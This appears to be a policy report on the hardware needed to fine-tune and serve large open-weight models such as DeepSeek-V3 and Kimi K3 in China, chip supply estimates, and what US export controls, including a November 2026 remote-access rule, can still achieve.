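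Adapting a finished model takes far fewer GPUs. Tencent Cloud recommends 64 for full fine-tuning of Hunyuan-Large and eight for LoRA. Tencent's training guide for a later model, *Hy3-preview*, also lists a minimum of eight GPUs for LoRA, in one server with at least 80 GB of memory per GPU, for texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Missing software support can still raise the requirement. Tencent Cloud doesn't support LoRA for V3 and R1, so its customers have to use the 256-GPU method.

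### Old cards beside newer ones

Many organisations own a mixture of old and new cards, and ordinary training software makes the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *HeterMoE* that old cards fall behind much more on an MoE model's attention than on its experts. The V100 ran experts at about 80 percent of the speed of the A40, a card from the A100's generation. But on attention with 64,000-token texts, the A40 was 3.7 times as fast, partly because the V100 can't run FlashAttention, the standard fast method.

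HeterMoE therefore puts attention on the newer A40s and experts on the older V100s. It splits each batch into pieces so the A40s can work on one piece while the V100s work on another. With short texts the A40s would finish early, so the system moves some experts back to them.

A mixed group of two A40s and two V100s trained at 95 percent of the speed of four A40s on average, and at 1.66 times the speed of four V100s. Two A100s were only 14 percent faster than the mixed group. V100s can therefore still be useful if their owner has newer cards to pair them with.

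It is unclear how well this would work for a model like V3. The test models had 1.2 to 4.3 billion parameters and four to eight layers. Fully training V3's routed experts would take 10.5 TB of memory, more than 650 of the 16 GB V100s that Wu and colleagues used. Training would also need a fast network. On rented Amazon servers with 20-gigabit links, communication took up to 70 percent of the training time, and the team had to simulate a faster network by sending less data.

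### Ascend: a 718-billion-parameter model and a reported failure

In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu team describes training a 718-billion-parameter model, larger than V3, on about 6,000 of Huawei's own Ascend chips. The system processed 1.46 million tokens a second at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. An earlier set-up with about 4,000 chips processed 0.61 million tokens a second at 18.9 percent.

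Much of the improvement came from moving less data between servers and overlapping the transfers with calculation. The team also saved memory by recalculating only some activations and storing others in the servers' main memory. They predicted how busy each expert would be and moved experts between chips to even out the load.

Huawei fitted its model to the chip by simulating about 10,000 designs and picking one whose matrices divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that an Ascend core multiplies. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model can't choose its design, but V3 happens to be a good fit. One of the eight best designs in the simulation matched V3 in number of layers, width, and number and size of experts.

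DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly failed to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips. Press reports in August 2025, based on unnamed sources, said that it never completed a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and that it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for serving. DeepSeek hasn't published an account of this, and Huawei's success is also known only from Huawei's own paper.

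Both reports may be accurate, because Huawei's team controlled the model, the chips and the software, while DeepSeek had to adapt its own methods to an unfamiliar system. But both concern training from scratch, in which thousands of chips must work together for weeks. A LoRA run on a few dozen chips lasts hours, and a crash loses little work if the software saves its progress. The main danger is a silent error like the one Yu encountered when serving DeepSeek-V4-Flash, since a wrong gradient can spoil a model without stopping the run. It is safer to start with a small model, and the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up only a quarter of a 64 GB Ascend card.

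### Why reinforcement learning depends on generation

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, whereas the fine-tuning described so far uses existing texts. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the optimiser makes the better answers more likely. Developers use this to improve reasoning, programming and tool use.

The model has to generate all those answers token by token, and they can be long. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used an average of 9,800 tokens per problem from the AIME mathematics competition. Generation and training became up to five times as fast when models trained partly on answers that stopped early.

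LoRA loses very little in reinforcement learning. In Thinking Machines' mathematics tests, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. This may be because a score of right or wrong contains only about one bit of information, however long the answer is. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters.

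Reinforcement learning should suit the H20 better than other fine-tuning does, because the H20 is stronger at generating text than at arithmetic. At Ant Group's busiest setting, an H20 generates 714 tokens a second from R1, and on the assumptions of the worked example it can train on about 300 a second. An H800 generates 1,850 and trains on about 2,000. Generating a token and then training on it therefore takes 4.7 milliseconds on an H20 and 1.0 on an H800. This means the H20 does 22 percent as much work as an H800, compared with 15 percent in ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is limited because the training step takes up 70 percent of the H20's time.

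The H20 does better when few answers are in progress, for example at the end of a round, when everything else is waiting for the last long answers. A company could also use H20s to generate answers and A100s to train. By the same arithmetic, sixteen H20s would keep about eighteen A100s busy. LoRA makes this split practical because only the adapters have to move between the two groups after each step.

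### Reinforcement learning on Kimi K3

LMSYS trained Kimi K3 with LoRA reinforcement learning for 12 hours on 64 GB300s, using rank-32 adapters. K3's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13 of 30 problems to 23, and was still rising when the run ended.

Some of that gain may come from K3 learning to finish its answers sooner. LMSYS cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, in both training and the test, and counted unfinished answers as wrong.

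The same chips alternated between generation and training. For generation, K3 stayed in its released 4-bit format, with 16-bit adapters added on top. The training copy was entirely in 16 bits. Generation used up to 225 GiB per chip, and training used about 155 GiB at the start. A chip with 277 GiB couldn't hold both at their peak, so each program released memory while the other ran. The 4-bit weights never had to move, because only the adapters changed.

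The run shows that the method works on a model of this size, but it was inefficient. Its 60 steps of 64 answers each came to at most 15.7 million tokens in 12 hours, or about six per second per chip. The same kind of chip handled 2,808 tokens a second, including both input and output, when LMSYS tuned it for serving K3.

LMSYS has not reported a run of this kind on any of the older or restricted chips. The training copy alone took up about 10.7 TB of memory across the 64 chips, enough to fill at least 111 H20s. A 4-bit training copy would need far less memory, but LMSYS's software would have to support it.

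Users who don't need to own the chips can pay for fine-tuning as a hosted service. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* advertises LoRA training on K3, priced by the token, with many customers' adapters sharing one copy of the weights. The company says a small reinforcement-learning run, with 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens, costs about $65 and takes 30 to 60 minutes. It recommends full fine-tuning for broader changes, such as teaching a new language or many unrelated tasks at once.

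### What each chip allows

A single gaming card is enough to fine-tune small models. Three or four cards in a large server can also give V3 a new style or a narrow skill from a few million tokens. A reinforcement-learning run as small as Fireworks' example would take about half a day on such a server, if the software supported it and the server generated text as fast as the best offloading systems do. A run that needs hundreds of millions of tokens would take months.

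Sixteen H20s can do most of the LoRA training an organisation would want on V3, including reinforcement learning. Sixteen 80 GB A100s should finish ordinary LoRA runs in half the time the H20s take, provided the software can keep the frozen weights in 8 bits or fewer, because the 16-bit weights don't fit in memory. V100s are useful mainly to support newer cards. Full fine-tuning of V3 takes well over a hundred H20s or A100s, which a large company may own but few other users do.

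The 910C has enough memory and arithmetic speed for all of these methods, and Huawei's own results suggest that Ascend clusters can fully fine-tune models of any size. For teams without Huawei's help, the main risk is the software, and they would be wise to check a short run against the same run on an Nvidia chip before trusting a long one.

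## How much use can the available chips support, and will that last as models grow?

The chips already in China could probably generate more than ten million answers at once with a model like DeepSeek-R1. This estimate is rough because neither Nvidia nor Huawei publishes how many chips it has delivered there. The same chips produce fewer tokens with the largest open models, which have quadrupled in size since DeepSeek-V3. But models small enough to run on one gaming card keep catching up with the previous year's large models.

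### Counting H20s

Nvidia's revenue in China puts an upper limit on the number of H20s sold there. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), a stock-market commentary, puts the company's sales in China and Hong Kong at $17.1 billion in 2024 and $11.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025. At roughly $12,000 per H20, the combined total would buy 2.4 million cards. The real number must be well below this, since the revenue also includes gaming cards, networking equipment and other products. By late 2025 H20 sales had nearly stopped, at about $50 million in a quarter, or some 4,000 cards.

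James reports a higher count, with Chinese buyers taking about 4 million accelerators of all kinds in 2025, including 2.36 million from Nvidia and AMD. But if Nvidia's sales had continued at the same rate for the whole year, they would equal about $6,400 per unit, around half the price of an H20. Many of those units were therefore cheaper cards, or Nvidia billed them through other countries. The calculations below use one million H20s, a round number that is easy to scale.

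### H200s approved and H200s delivered

The United States has approved far more H200s than China has received. The usual figure for approvals, about 879,000, comes from export-licence records that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that this figure covers December 2025 to May 2026 and includes AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. Companies had applied for 3.4 million chips. Tencent got permission for 150,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and got 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). The committee's numbers are better evidence than earlier press accounts, which put the allowance at up to 100,000 per company, because they come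 from the licence records.

An approval only permits a sale, and Reuters could not say how many of the chips had shipped. In August, ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 H200s each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, also based on Reuters, says several large internet companies had obtained about that many by November. If all ten companies that Reuters counted as approved for H200s received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000.

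Nvidia's accounts suggest a number of that size. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $24,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. Business Today treats the whole $2.4 billion as H200 revenue, but Financial Express cautions that Nvidia did not say how much of it came from the H200.

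The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are harder to reconcile with these accounts. Business Today puts the previous quarter's H200 sales to China at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the two quarters together brought in at most about $3.5 billion. If all 600,000 had been sold, that would be under $6,000 per chip, half the price of the much weaker H20, so most of them may still belong to Nvidia. James mentions a report that the company had 500,000 in inventory.

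The H200s that did arrive may not be used much for serving models. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who think Beijing relented in July to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" until Chinese chips improve. Companies had to explain why they couldn't use a Chinese chip, which is easier to do for training than for serving.

### Huawei's output

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei makes vary by a factor of two or more. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) collects several for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies, enough for 750,000 of the two-die 910Cs, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of high-bandwidth memory.

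James reports that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping US controls. His middle case for that year assumed a million Ascend chips, half of them 910Cs and half from the 950 series, and a case he considers very aggressive assumed two million. These assumptions are on the high side for Huawei, which makes it harder to reach his conclusion that the company can't catch up.

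Another estimate comes from a transcript, leaked in July, of a closed investor meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly held on 20 May. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine. In it, Liang says he wants 200,000 Huawei accelerators to train a frontier model and has been allocated 16,000. He puts Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 and expects the shortage to last around three years. The 750,000 fits the other estimates, but this is weak evidence that the transcript is genuine, because a forger could have used those estimates. DeepSeek's plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia doesn't contradict the transcript, because the planned installation could take years to fill.

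| Chips | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | below 2.4 million | Ceiling from Nvidia's sales in China, 2024 to autumn 2025 |
| H200 and MI325X | 879,000 | US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200 | 600,000 | Reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 |
| H200 | perhaps 30,000 to 100,000 | Obtained by Chinese internet companies |
| Ascend 910C | 600,000 | Huawei's plan for 2026 |
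| All Ascend | 750,000 | Huawei's capacity in 2026, from the unconfirmed transcript |
| All Ascend | 1 million | McGuire's middle assumption for 2026 |

### From chips to answers

DeepSeek's whole public service in early 2025 would have needed about 4,400 H20s at Ant Group's benchmark speeds, or about 1,550 Ascend 910Cs at Huawei's. A million H20s could therefore run about 230 such services, and a year's planned output of 910Cs could run nearly 390. Together, these chips could process about 480 trillion tokens a day with R1, counting input and output, and write about 55 million answers at once.

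In practice the chips would do much less, because some are busy training models, many sit idle at night, and few operators have software as good as Ant's or Huawei's. If half the chips are unavailable and the rest run at half the benchmark speed, the total falls to about 120 trillion tokens a day and 14 million answers at once. DeepSeek says one of its clusters now handles 155 trillion tokens a day, but that cluster runs V4.1-Flash, which needs far less arithmetic per token than R1.

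Gaming cards add little to this total, however many Nvidia has sold, because each needs a server full of expensive memory to run R1. A million copies of the machine Wang and colleagues built would need $40–45 billion of memory at February 2026 prices. They would generate about 3 trillion tokens a day, compared with 38 trillion for a million H20s at Ant's speeds. Gaming cards matter much more for small models.

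### What 12,000,000 TPP can serve

The rule of November 2026 sets a limit of 12,000,000 TPP for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, a total that 758 H100s or H200s would reach. National Law Review calculates the equivalents for newer chips, such as 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 B300s. In servers of eight, 758 H100s draw up to about one megawatt, whereas in its guidance of May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

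In early 2025, DeepSeek was one of the world's best-known chatbots and used an average of about 1,800 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A data centre at the limit could have handled about 42 percent of DeepSeek's average load, or 34 percent of its peak. It could have produced about 70 billion output tokens a day, generating about 38,000 answers at once.

How many users this can serve depends on what they do. If each person chatting with a model receives 5,000 tokens of answers a day, the data centre could serve 14 million people. An agent that writes 20 tokens a second through an eight-hour working day produces 576,000 tokens, so the same chips could support about 122,000 agents.

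Agents also work with much longer contexts, which take up memory. V3's KV cache takes 9.8 GB for a session of 140,000 tokens, the median in SemiAnalysis' coding benchmark. The 758 H100s have about 61 TB of memory in total, enough for at most 6,200 such sessions even before counting the model's weights. Long sessions therefore cut the number of simultaneous answers from 38,000 to fewer than 6,200.

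The computation needed to read prompts varies even more. At DeepSeek's early-2025 processing rates, the data centre could read about 111 billion new input tokens a day. That is enough for roughly 800,000 requests if it reads all 140,000 tokens each time. It could handle nearly 100 million if 99.2 percent of each prompt came from a cache, the share SemiAnalysis calculated for a typical coding session. Both figures are too high because they leave out the extra attention computation that long texts require.

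A newer model, V4.1-Flash, relieves much of this pressure. It needs only about 0.12 GB of cache for a 140,000-token session, so cache memory would hardly limit the number of users. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP therefore doesn't set a fixed number of users, and improvements in model design raise the amount of work a data centre can do within it.

A Chinese company might also rent from several data centres. Three unconnected sites with 757 H100s each would have more chips than DeepSeek's whole fleet at its peak. Splitting chips across sites works better for serving than for training, because each user's request can be handled separately. But sites that share workloads count as one under the rule, so a system that sends each request to whichever site is free might cause them to be counted together.

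A site well below the limit could still need a licence if it is rented entirely to one Chinese company, because BIS now interprets another control, from 2023, as applying when a Chinese company is a data centre's main user, based on a 50 percent test. National Law Review notes that the November rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, since they haven't been exported.

### The same TPP with eight times the bandwidth

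TPP measures arithmetic alone, so chips with equal TPP can differ greatly in how much text they generate. These are the smallest groups of each chip that would exceed 12,000,000 TPP:

| Chip | Number | Combined memory (TB) | Combined bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 5,068 | 487 | 20,300 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,404 | 192 | 4,800 |
| H200 | 758 | 107 | 3,600 |
| H100 | 758 | 61 | 2,500 |
| B300 | 223 | about 65 | 1,800 |

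For the same TPP, the H20s have eight times the memory and bandwidth of the H100s. Their advantage in a real service would be smaller, because an H20's computing speed limits it when it serves many users. At Ant's speeds, 5,068 H20s could have carried DeepSeek's average load in early 2025 with about 15 percent to spare. Their total capacity would have been 2.8 times that of 758 H800s, which have the same combined TPP.

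The effect is reversed for newer chips. Nvidia has increased arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth, so 223 B300s have about 30 percent less combined bandwidth than 758 H100s. An operator can therefore generate more text under the limit with older chips, provided it can pay for the electricity and floor space.

The November threshold does not include bandwidth, although BIS's January 2026 rule on licences for China does.

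H20s don't count as restricted chips under the published thresholds. The November rule covers items under 3A090 and some related entries, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 3A090 limits. The government later notified Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would require a licence, but the notice didn't change the chip's classification.

On a plain reading, a foreign data centre could therefore install thousands of H20s for Chinese customers without reaching the November limit. But BIS can still require a licence by informing a company that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk. H20s might also count towards the total when the same data centre tries to buy H100s, because National Law Review describes the aggregate as the sum across all the chips in a group. The question may not arise in practice, because Nvidia made the H20 for customers in China and most of the cards are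 there.

### The largest models are outgrowing single servers

Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessor, K2.5, and takes at least 1,400 GB in its released 4-bit format. That is too large for a single server with eight H20s (768 GB), 910Cs (1,024 GB), H200s (1,128 GB) or Huawei's new 950DTs (1,152 GB). Two H200 servers can hold it, with more than 800 GB left for users' caches, but an H20 owner realistically needs three H20 servers.

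The cards need memory for the cache as well as the weights. LMSYS describes two ordinary ways to divide K3's attention among cards, and both waste memory. If every card keeps its own copy of the attention weights, each copy takes 72 GB, leaving 24 GB on an H20 and 8 GB on an H100 for everything else. If the cards split the weights instead, each must store the full cache, as with V3.

With K3's weights split evenly across three H20 servers, each card would have about 38 GB free. If every card kept a full copy of the cache, the servers could hold only about ten coding sessions of 140,000 tokens. LMSYS instead divides the cache among eight cards, giving each the cache for every eighth token, and combines the partial results at each layer. By the same arithmetic, dividing it among all 24 cards would raise the limit to about 215 sessions. Whether a small H20 cluster can serve K3 to an organisation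 therefore depends heavily on software that LMSYS tested on GB300s.

K3 needs nearly three times as much arithmetic per token as V3, so the same number of busy H20s would produce a little over a third as many tokens with K3, not counting attention. A million H20s would produce about 14 trillion output tokens a day, compared with 38 trillion with V3.

New chips could make up for this, but most would have to come from Huawei, since Nvidia has stopped shipping Hopper products to China. McGuire argues that Chinese production grows linearly while demand grows exponentially. In his middle case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Their combined TPP grows almost linearly, from about 5 billion to 10 billion to 16 billion, because the 950 series computes more slowly than the 910C.

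The outlook for serving is better when measured by memory bandwidth. If every 950 were a DT, the version with faster memory, combined bandwidth would more than double each year, from about 1.3 million TB a second in 2025 to 3.6 million in 2026 and 8 million in 2027. It would reach only 3.2 million in 2027 if they were all PRs. Huawei's supply of fast memory may therefore matter as much for serving as the number of processors it can make.

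### Small models on one gaming card

While the largest models grow, the size needed for a given level of skill is falling. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could run open models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. If that lag still holds in December 2026, models running on a single card would now match the best models released between December 2025 and June 2026. This extrapolation may be optimistic, because even the best open models of any size trailed the closed ones by about four months in Epoch AI's measurements this year, and a model that fits on one card can store much less knowledge.

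The estimate relied heavily on tests with short questions, such as GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI itself cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. A good score on such a test is also weak evidence that a model can work through a long programming job without losing track.

The card's memory is also an obstacle for agents. A 30-billion-parameter model takes 15 GB in 4 bits, which leaves about 17 GB on a 5090. The cache for a 140,000-token session would fit if it were as compact as V3's, at about 10 GB, but a cache like Llama-3.1 405B's would take 72 GB. Small models with newer attention designs, like V4.1-Flash's, could avoid the problem.

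For shorter work, one card is fast enough. A 5090's bandwidth allows up to 120 tokens a second from a dense model of that size, and a 4090's allows about 67. With a cache like V3's, a 5090 has room for two dozen conversations of 10,000 tokens, so a small office could share it. Because this doesn't require a server full of memory, millions of gaming cards that could contribute almost nothing to running R1 become useful.

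### Who loses and who gains

Growth in the largest models hurts individuals first. A person who spent a few thousand dollars on server memory in 2025 could run the best open model of the time, whereas the memory alone for K3 costs around $50,000 at February's prices. An organisation with one server would similarly need two or three, with a network between them. A mass service is less affected because it already spreads each model over dozens of chips and can easily hold K3, but it must do more arithmetic for every token.

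Small models help the same individuals and organisations if last year's performance is good enough, as it often will be for drafting, translation or answering questions about a set of documents. Someone who needs the strongest open model for long agent tasks gains much less and still has to buy or rent several servers.

A company with a very large number of users can serve more traffic on the same chips by switching to better small models, as DeepSeek did when it moved V4 Pro's traffic to V4.1-Flash. But DeepSeek's reported traffic rose about two-hundredfold in less than two years, far more than any saving from the smaller model, so the number of chips still limits how much such a company can serve.

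## What can chip controls still do about the use of a released model?

Chip controls can limit how many people a Chinese company serves with a model whose weights are public, raise that company's costs and delay the next model by some months. They can't stop anyone from running or altering the released model. They barely affect individuals and small groups, who need few chips and in most countries can buy them without a licence.

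### Four aims and three kinds of user

People who disagree about chip controls often have different aims in mind, and the controls do much better on some than on others.

| Aim | Individual or small group | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny access to the model | Fails: a gaming card in a large server is enough | Fails: one to three servers are enough | Fails |
| Limit how widely it is used | Money runs out before the rules apply | Works against Chinese companies with mass services | Limits use across the economy, but not a government's priorities |
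| Raise the cost | Little effect | Can more than double the number of chips needed | Real, but a state can pay |
| Slow the next model | Delays what they can download | Months | Months |

Denying access fails because people already have the hardware. US rules apply when a chip crosses a border, changes hands or changes use, and they don't take chips back from their owners. IFP estimated in April 2025 that China had roughly a million H20s, and eight together are enough to run DeepSeek-R1. The rules also sort buyers by country, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since a fraud ring in Germany can order the same Nvidia cards as a German university.

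Some misuse requires running many copies of a model at once, so the number of chips matters. Suppose a group wants to run 1,000 R1 agents, each writing about 21 tokens a second. At Ant Group's speeds, it would need about 64 H20s, which would have cost roughly $770,000 in April 2025. The chips' combined TPP is about 1 percent of the November 2026 limit for foreign data centres, so the group's budget restricts it far more than the rule does.

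A state can put its most important uses first. If China set aside 1,000 of its million H20s, those chips could generate about 16,000 answers at once at the same speed. A shortage of chips would therefore hold back ordinary businesses and consumers long before it affected an intelligence agency.

The controls raise costs mainly for Chinese companies, which need about 2.4 times as many H20s as H800s to provide the same service. The rise in memory prices has mattered more than any export rule for someone running R1 at home.

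Controls have the most effect on models that don't exist yet. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on GB300 servers in Thailand. A rule that kept Moonshot off those servers might have delayed K3, but it can't recall the model's weights now that they are public.

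### Should the United States restrict chips that are good at inference?

Until 2025, US chip controls mostly targeted training. IFP argued that this focus was out of date because developers now use inference to improve models as well as to run them. Models write synthetic training data and produce the answers that are scored in reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as R1 also do better when they can generate more tokens before answering. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more H20s, and IFP wanted the government to stop the shipments. Somala's *Ban the H20* made a similar case.

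IFP suggested two ways to write such a rule. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory of a kind that already needs a licence when sold separately. This would not affect gaming cards, which use a different kind of memory. Or BIS could add a memory bandwidth limit to the thresholds and adjust it as chips change.

The argument is strongest on scale, since 1.3 million H20s running at Ant's speeds could generate about 49 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek-V3. It is weaker on capability, because the H20's slow arithmetic still limits it in reinforcement learning. Model designers can also reduce the need for bandwidth, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash.

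IFP also pointed out that the government could use an existing rule. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for many ordinary chips if they know the buyer will put them in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP calculated that an H20 cluster counts as a supercomputer at about 2,700 cards, roughly three-fifths of what DeepSeek's early-2025 service would have needed. The three buyers would have had to spread their order over some 500 data centres to stay below that limit. The government halted H20 sales on these grounds shortly after IFP published its report, then agreed to let them resume although the supercomputer rule was still in force.

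### Limiting quantity

Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, has argued that controls work mainly by limiting how much AI a country can run. On this view, a good Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls failed. A country with fewer chips can still build one, but it can run fewer copies for fewer users and has less computing power left for experiments.

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods have two effects. A given level of performance needs less computing power, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and those with the most chips can reach a still higher level (the performance effect). Large developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before it spreads.

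The hardware evidence supports this fairly well. R1 runs on one server, but DeepSeek's public service used about 1,800 H800s. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. American companies keep the advantage of having more chips even as models become more efficient, because they can copy an efficient design too, especially when its developer publishes it.

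The number of copies of a model matters much less for misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon or a computer virus may need only one. The limit Heim describes doesn't affect that person and helps only by giving others more time to prepare.

### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

The Trump administration and Nvidia have defended sales of older chips to China as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to do this while holding back the best ones. Developers who write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, have a reason to buy Nvidia chips again. The sales also pay for Nvidia's research and give Washington something it can later withhold.

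Allowing H200 sales to China could make some companies there dependent on Nvidia's chips. Yu needed twelve patches to get a new DeepSeek model working on Ascend chips, and a company with CUDA software and no kernel engineers would want to avoid that work. But the policy can't create dependence unless the chips arrive, and Beijing kept out most of the approved H200s because it doesn't want its companies to depend on them.

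Using the leverage also weakens it. When the administration halted H20 sales, any Chinese company that had planned around the chip learned that Washington could cut off its supply without notice. DeepSeek has since published versions of its main kernel libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips.

The policy would also have had a major drawback if it had worked as planned. At DeepSeek's early-2025 speeds, the roughly 879,000 chips that the US approved for China could have run the company's whole public service nearly 490 times over. If Heim's argument about quantity is right, that capacity is a reason to oppose the sales.

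### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

In May 2025, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang called the controls a failure, saying they had cost Nvidia about half of its share of the Chinese market and encouraged local competitors. Many sceptics agree, and DeepSeek's work with Huawei fits the argument.

It is hard to tell how much the controls caused, though. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips. China also limited H200 imports in 2026, when the US was willing to allow them, which suggests it would have favored domestic chips even without the controls. The controls probably sped up an existing policy, since they gave companies like DeepSeek a commercial reason to help.

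Chinese chips can't quickly replace the computing power that the newest rule would take away. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad in large clusters. Measured by TPP, that is nearly twice what Huawei would make in 2026 under McGuire's middle assumption, which is on the high side.

Sceptics also argue that chip controls cannot prevent small-scale use of a model once its weights are released, and they are right. Supporters can accept this and still defend the controls as a way to limit the scale of use or slow the development of the next model. But they cannot claim that the controls keep a released model away from particular people.

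### The control on model weights

The US government has tried once to control models directly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list as item 4E091. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting trusted buyers keep access to models and chips.

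The control covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion operations each, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total, which is a twenty-seventh of the threshold. Kimi K3 has more active parameters, but it would still have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, not counting the operations used for attention.

BIS exempted all published weights, regardless of the model's size. US export rules generally don't apply to freely available information, and BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one. A strong open release could therefore exempt weaker closed models, and a developer could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights.

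The weight control also affected cloud computing. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS presumed some cloud services for Chinese companies would lead to an unauthorised export of a controlled model. If a Chinese customer trained a model above the threshold on rented chips, the finished weights would go to China. The presumption discouraged providers from renting out chips for very large training runs, but it did not cover renting them out to run a model that was already public.

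BIS never enforced any of this. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The control stayed in the regulations, and its legal status was unclear. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to decide whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule, according to Pillsbury. BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026.

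### The remote-access rule as a control on use

The rule that replaced it comes closer to controlling use, because it covers what a foreign data centre does with chips it already owns. BIS had taken a smaller step in May 2025, when it warned, according to Mondaq, that renting out chips to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. The November 2026 rule covers serving as well as training, so it can affect a company that only runs a released model.

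Enforcement starts with the chip seller. According to the National Law Review (2026), the seller must collect the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide these records, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators may have to change their contracts to find out who their customers' customers are.

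Checks like these can reveal who pays for the chips, who owns the payer and how many chips it uses, but they reveal much less about what it uses them for. An operator that rents out whole servers usually can't see which model a tenant runs, whether the tenant has removed the model's safeguards, or what people ask the model. The rule exempts computing for product and content recommendations, and an operator will mostly have to take a customer's word that its work qualifies.

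The rule is even harder to apply to services that sell answers over the internet, because it also covers supplying models to Chinese companies. A Singaporean firm that serves Kimi K3 to thousands of subscribers would have to work out which of them have Chinese parent companies. It is also unclear whether publishing weights openly counts as supplying a model to the Chinese companies that download them.

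The new licence requirement doesn't apply below 12,000,000 TPP. A site just under the limit could have handled about two-fifths of DeepSeek's load in early 2025, which is more than enough for any small group and most companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule leaves unclear whether a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to separate Chinese customers. If each customer counts separately, one data centre could rent 757 H100s to each of twenty Chinese companies. If they all count together, Chinese companies would need nearly 1,600 unconnected sites to replace the 1.2 million H100s that ChinaTalk estimates.

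The limit is still much tighter than the 50 percent test that BIS applies under its 2023 control. Under that test, a centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to a Chinese company. Nvidia seems to have worked from a similar test. Shortly before the rule came out, the company told data centres that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

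ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark and estimates that it could add about six months to the American lead if the Commerce Department enforces it. ChinaTalk also estimates, from its own model, that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. In April it had put the rented share of the total at more than a third. The six-month estimate also depends on how many of the data centres get licences. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and has given no criteria for judging them.

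Chinese laboratories publish many of the best open models, so a six-month delay would also make people outside China wait longer for the next one. Their wait would be shorter if Mistral, Amazon or another Western developer published an equally good model in the meantime.

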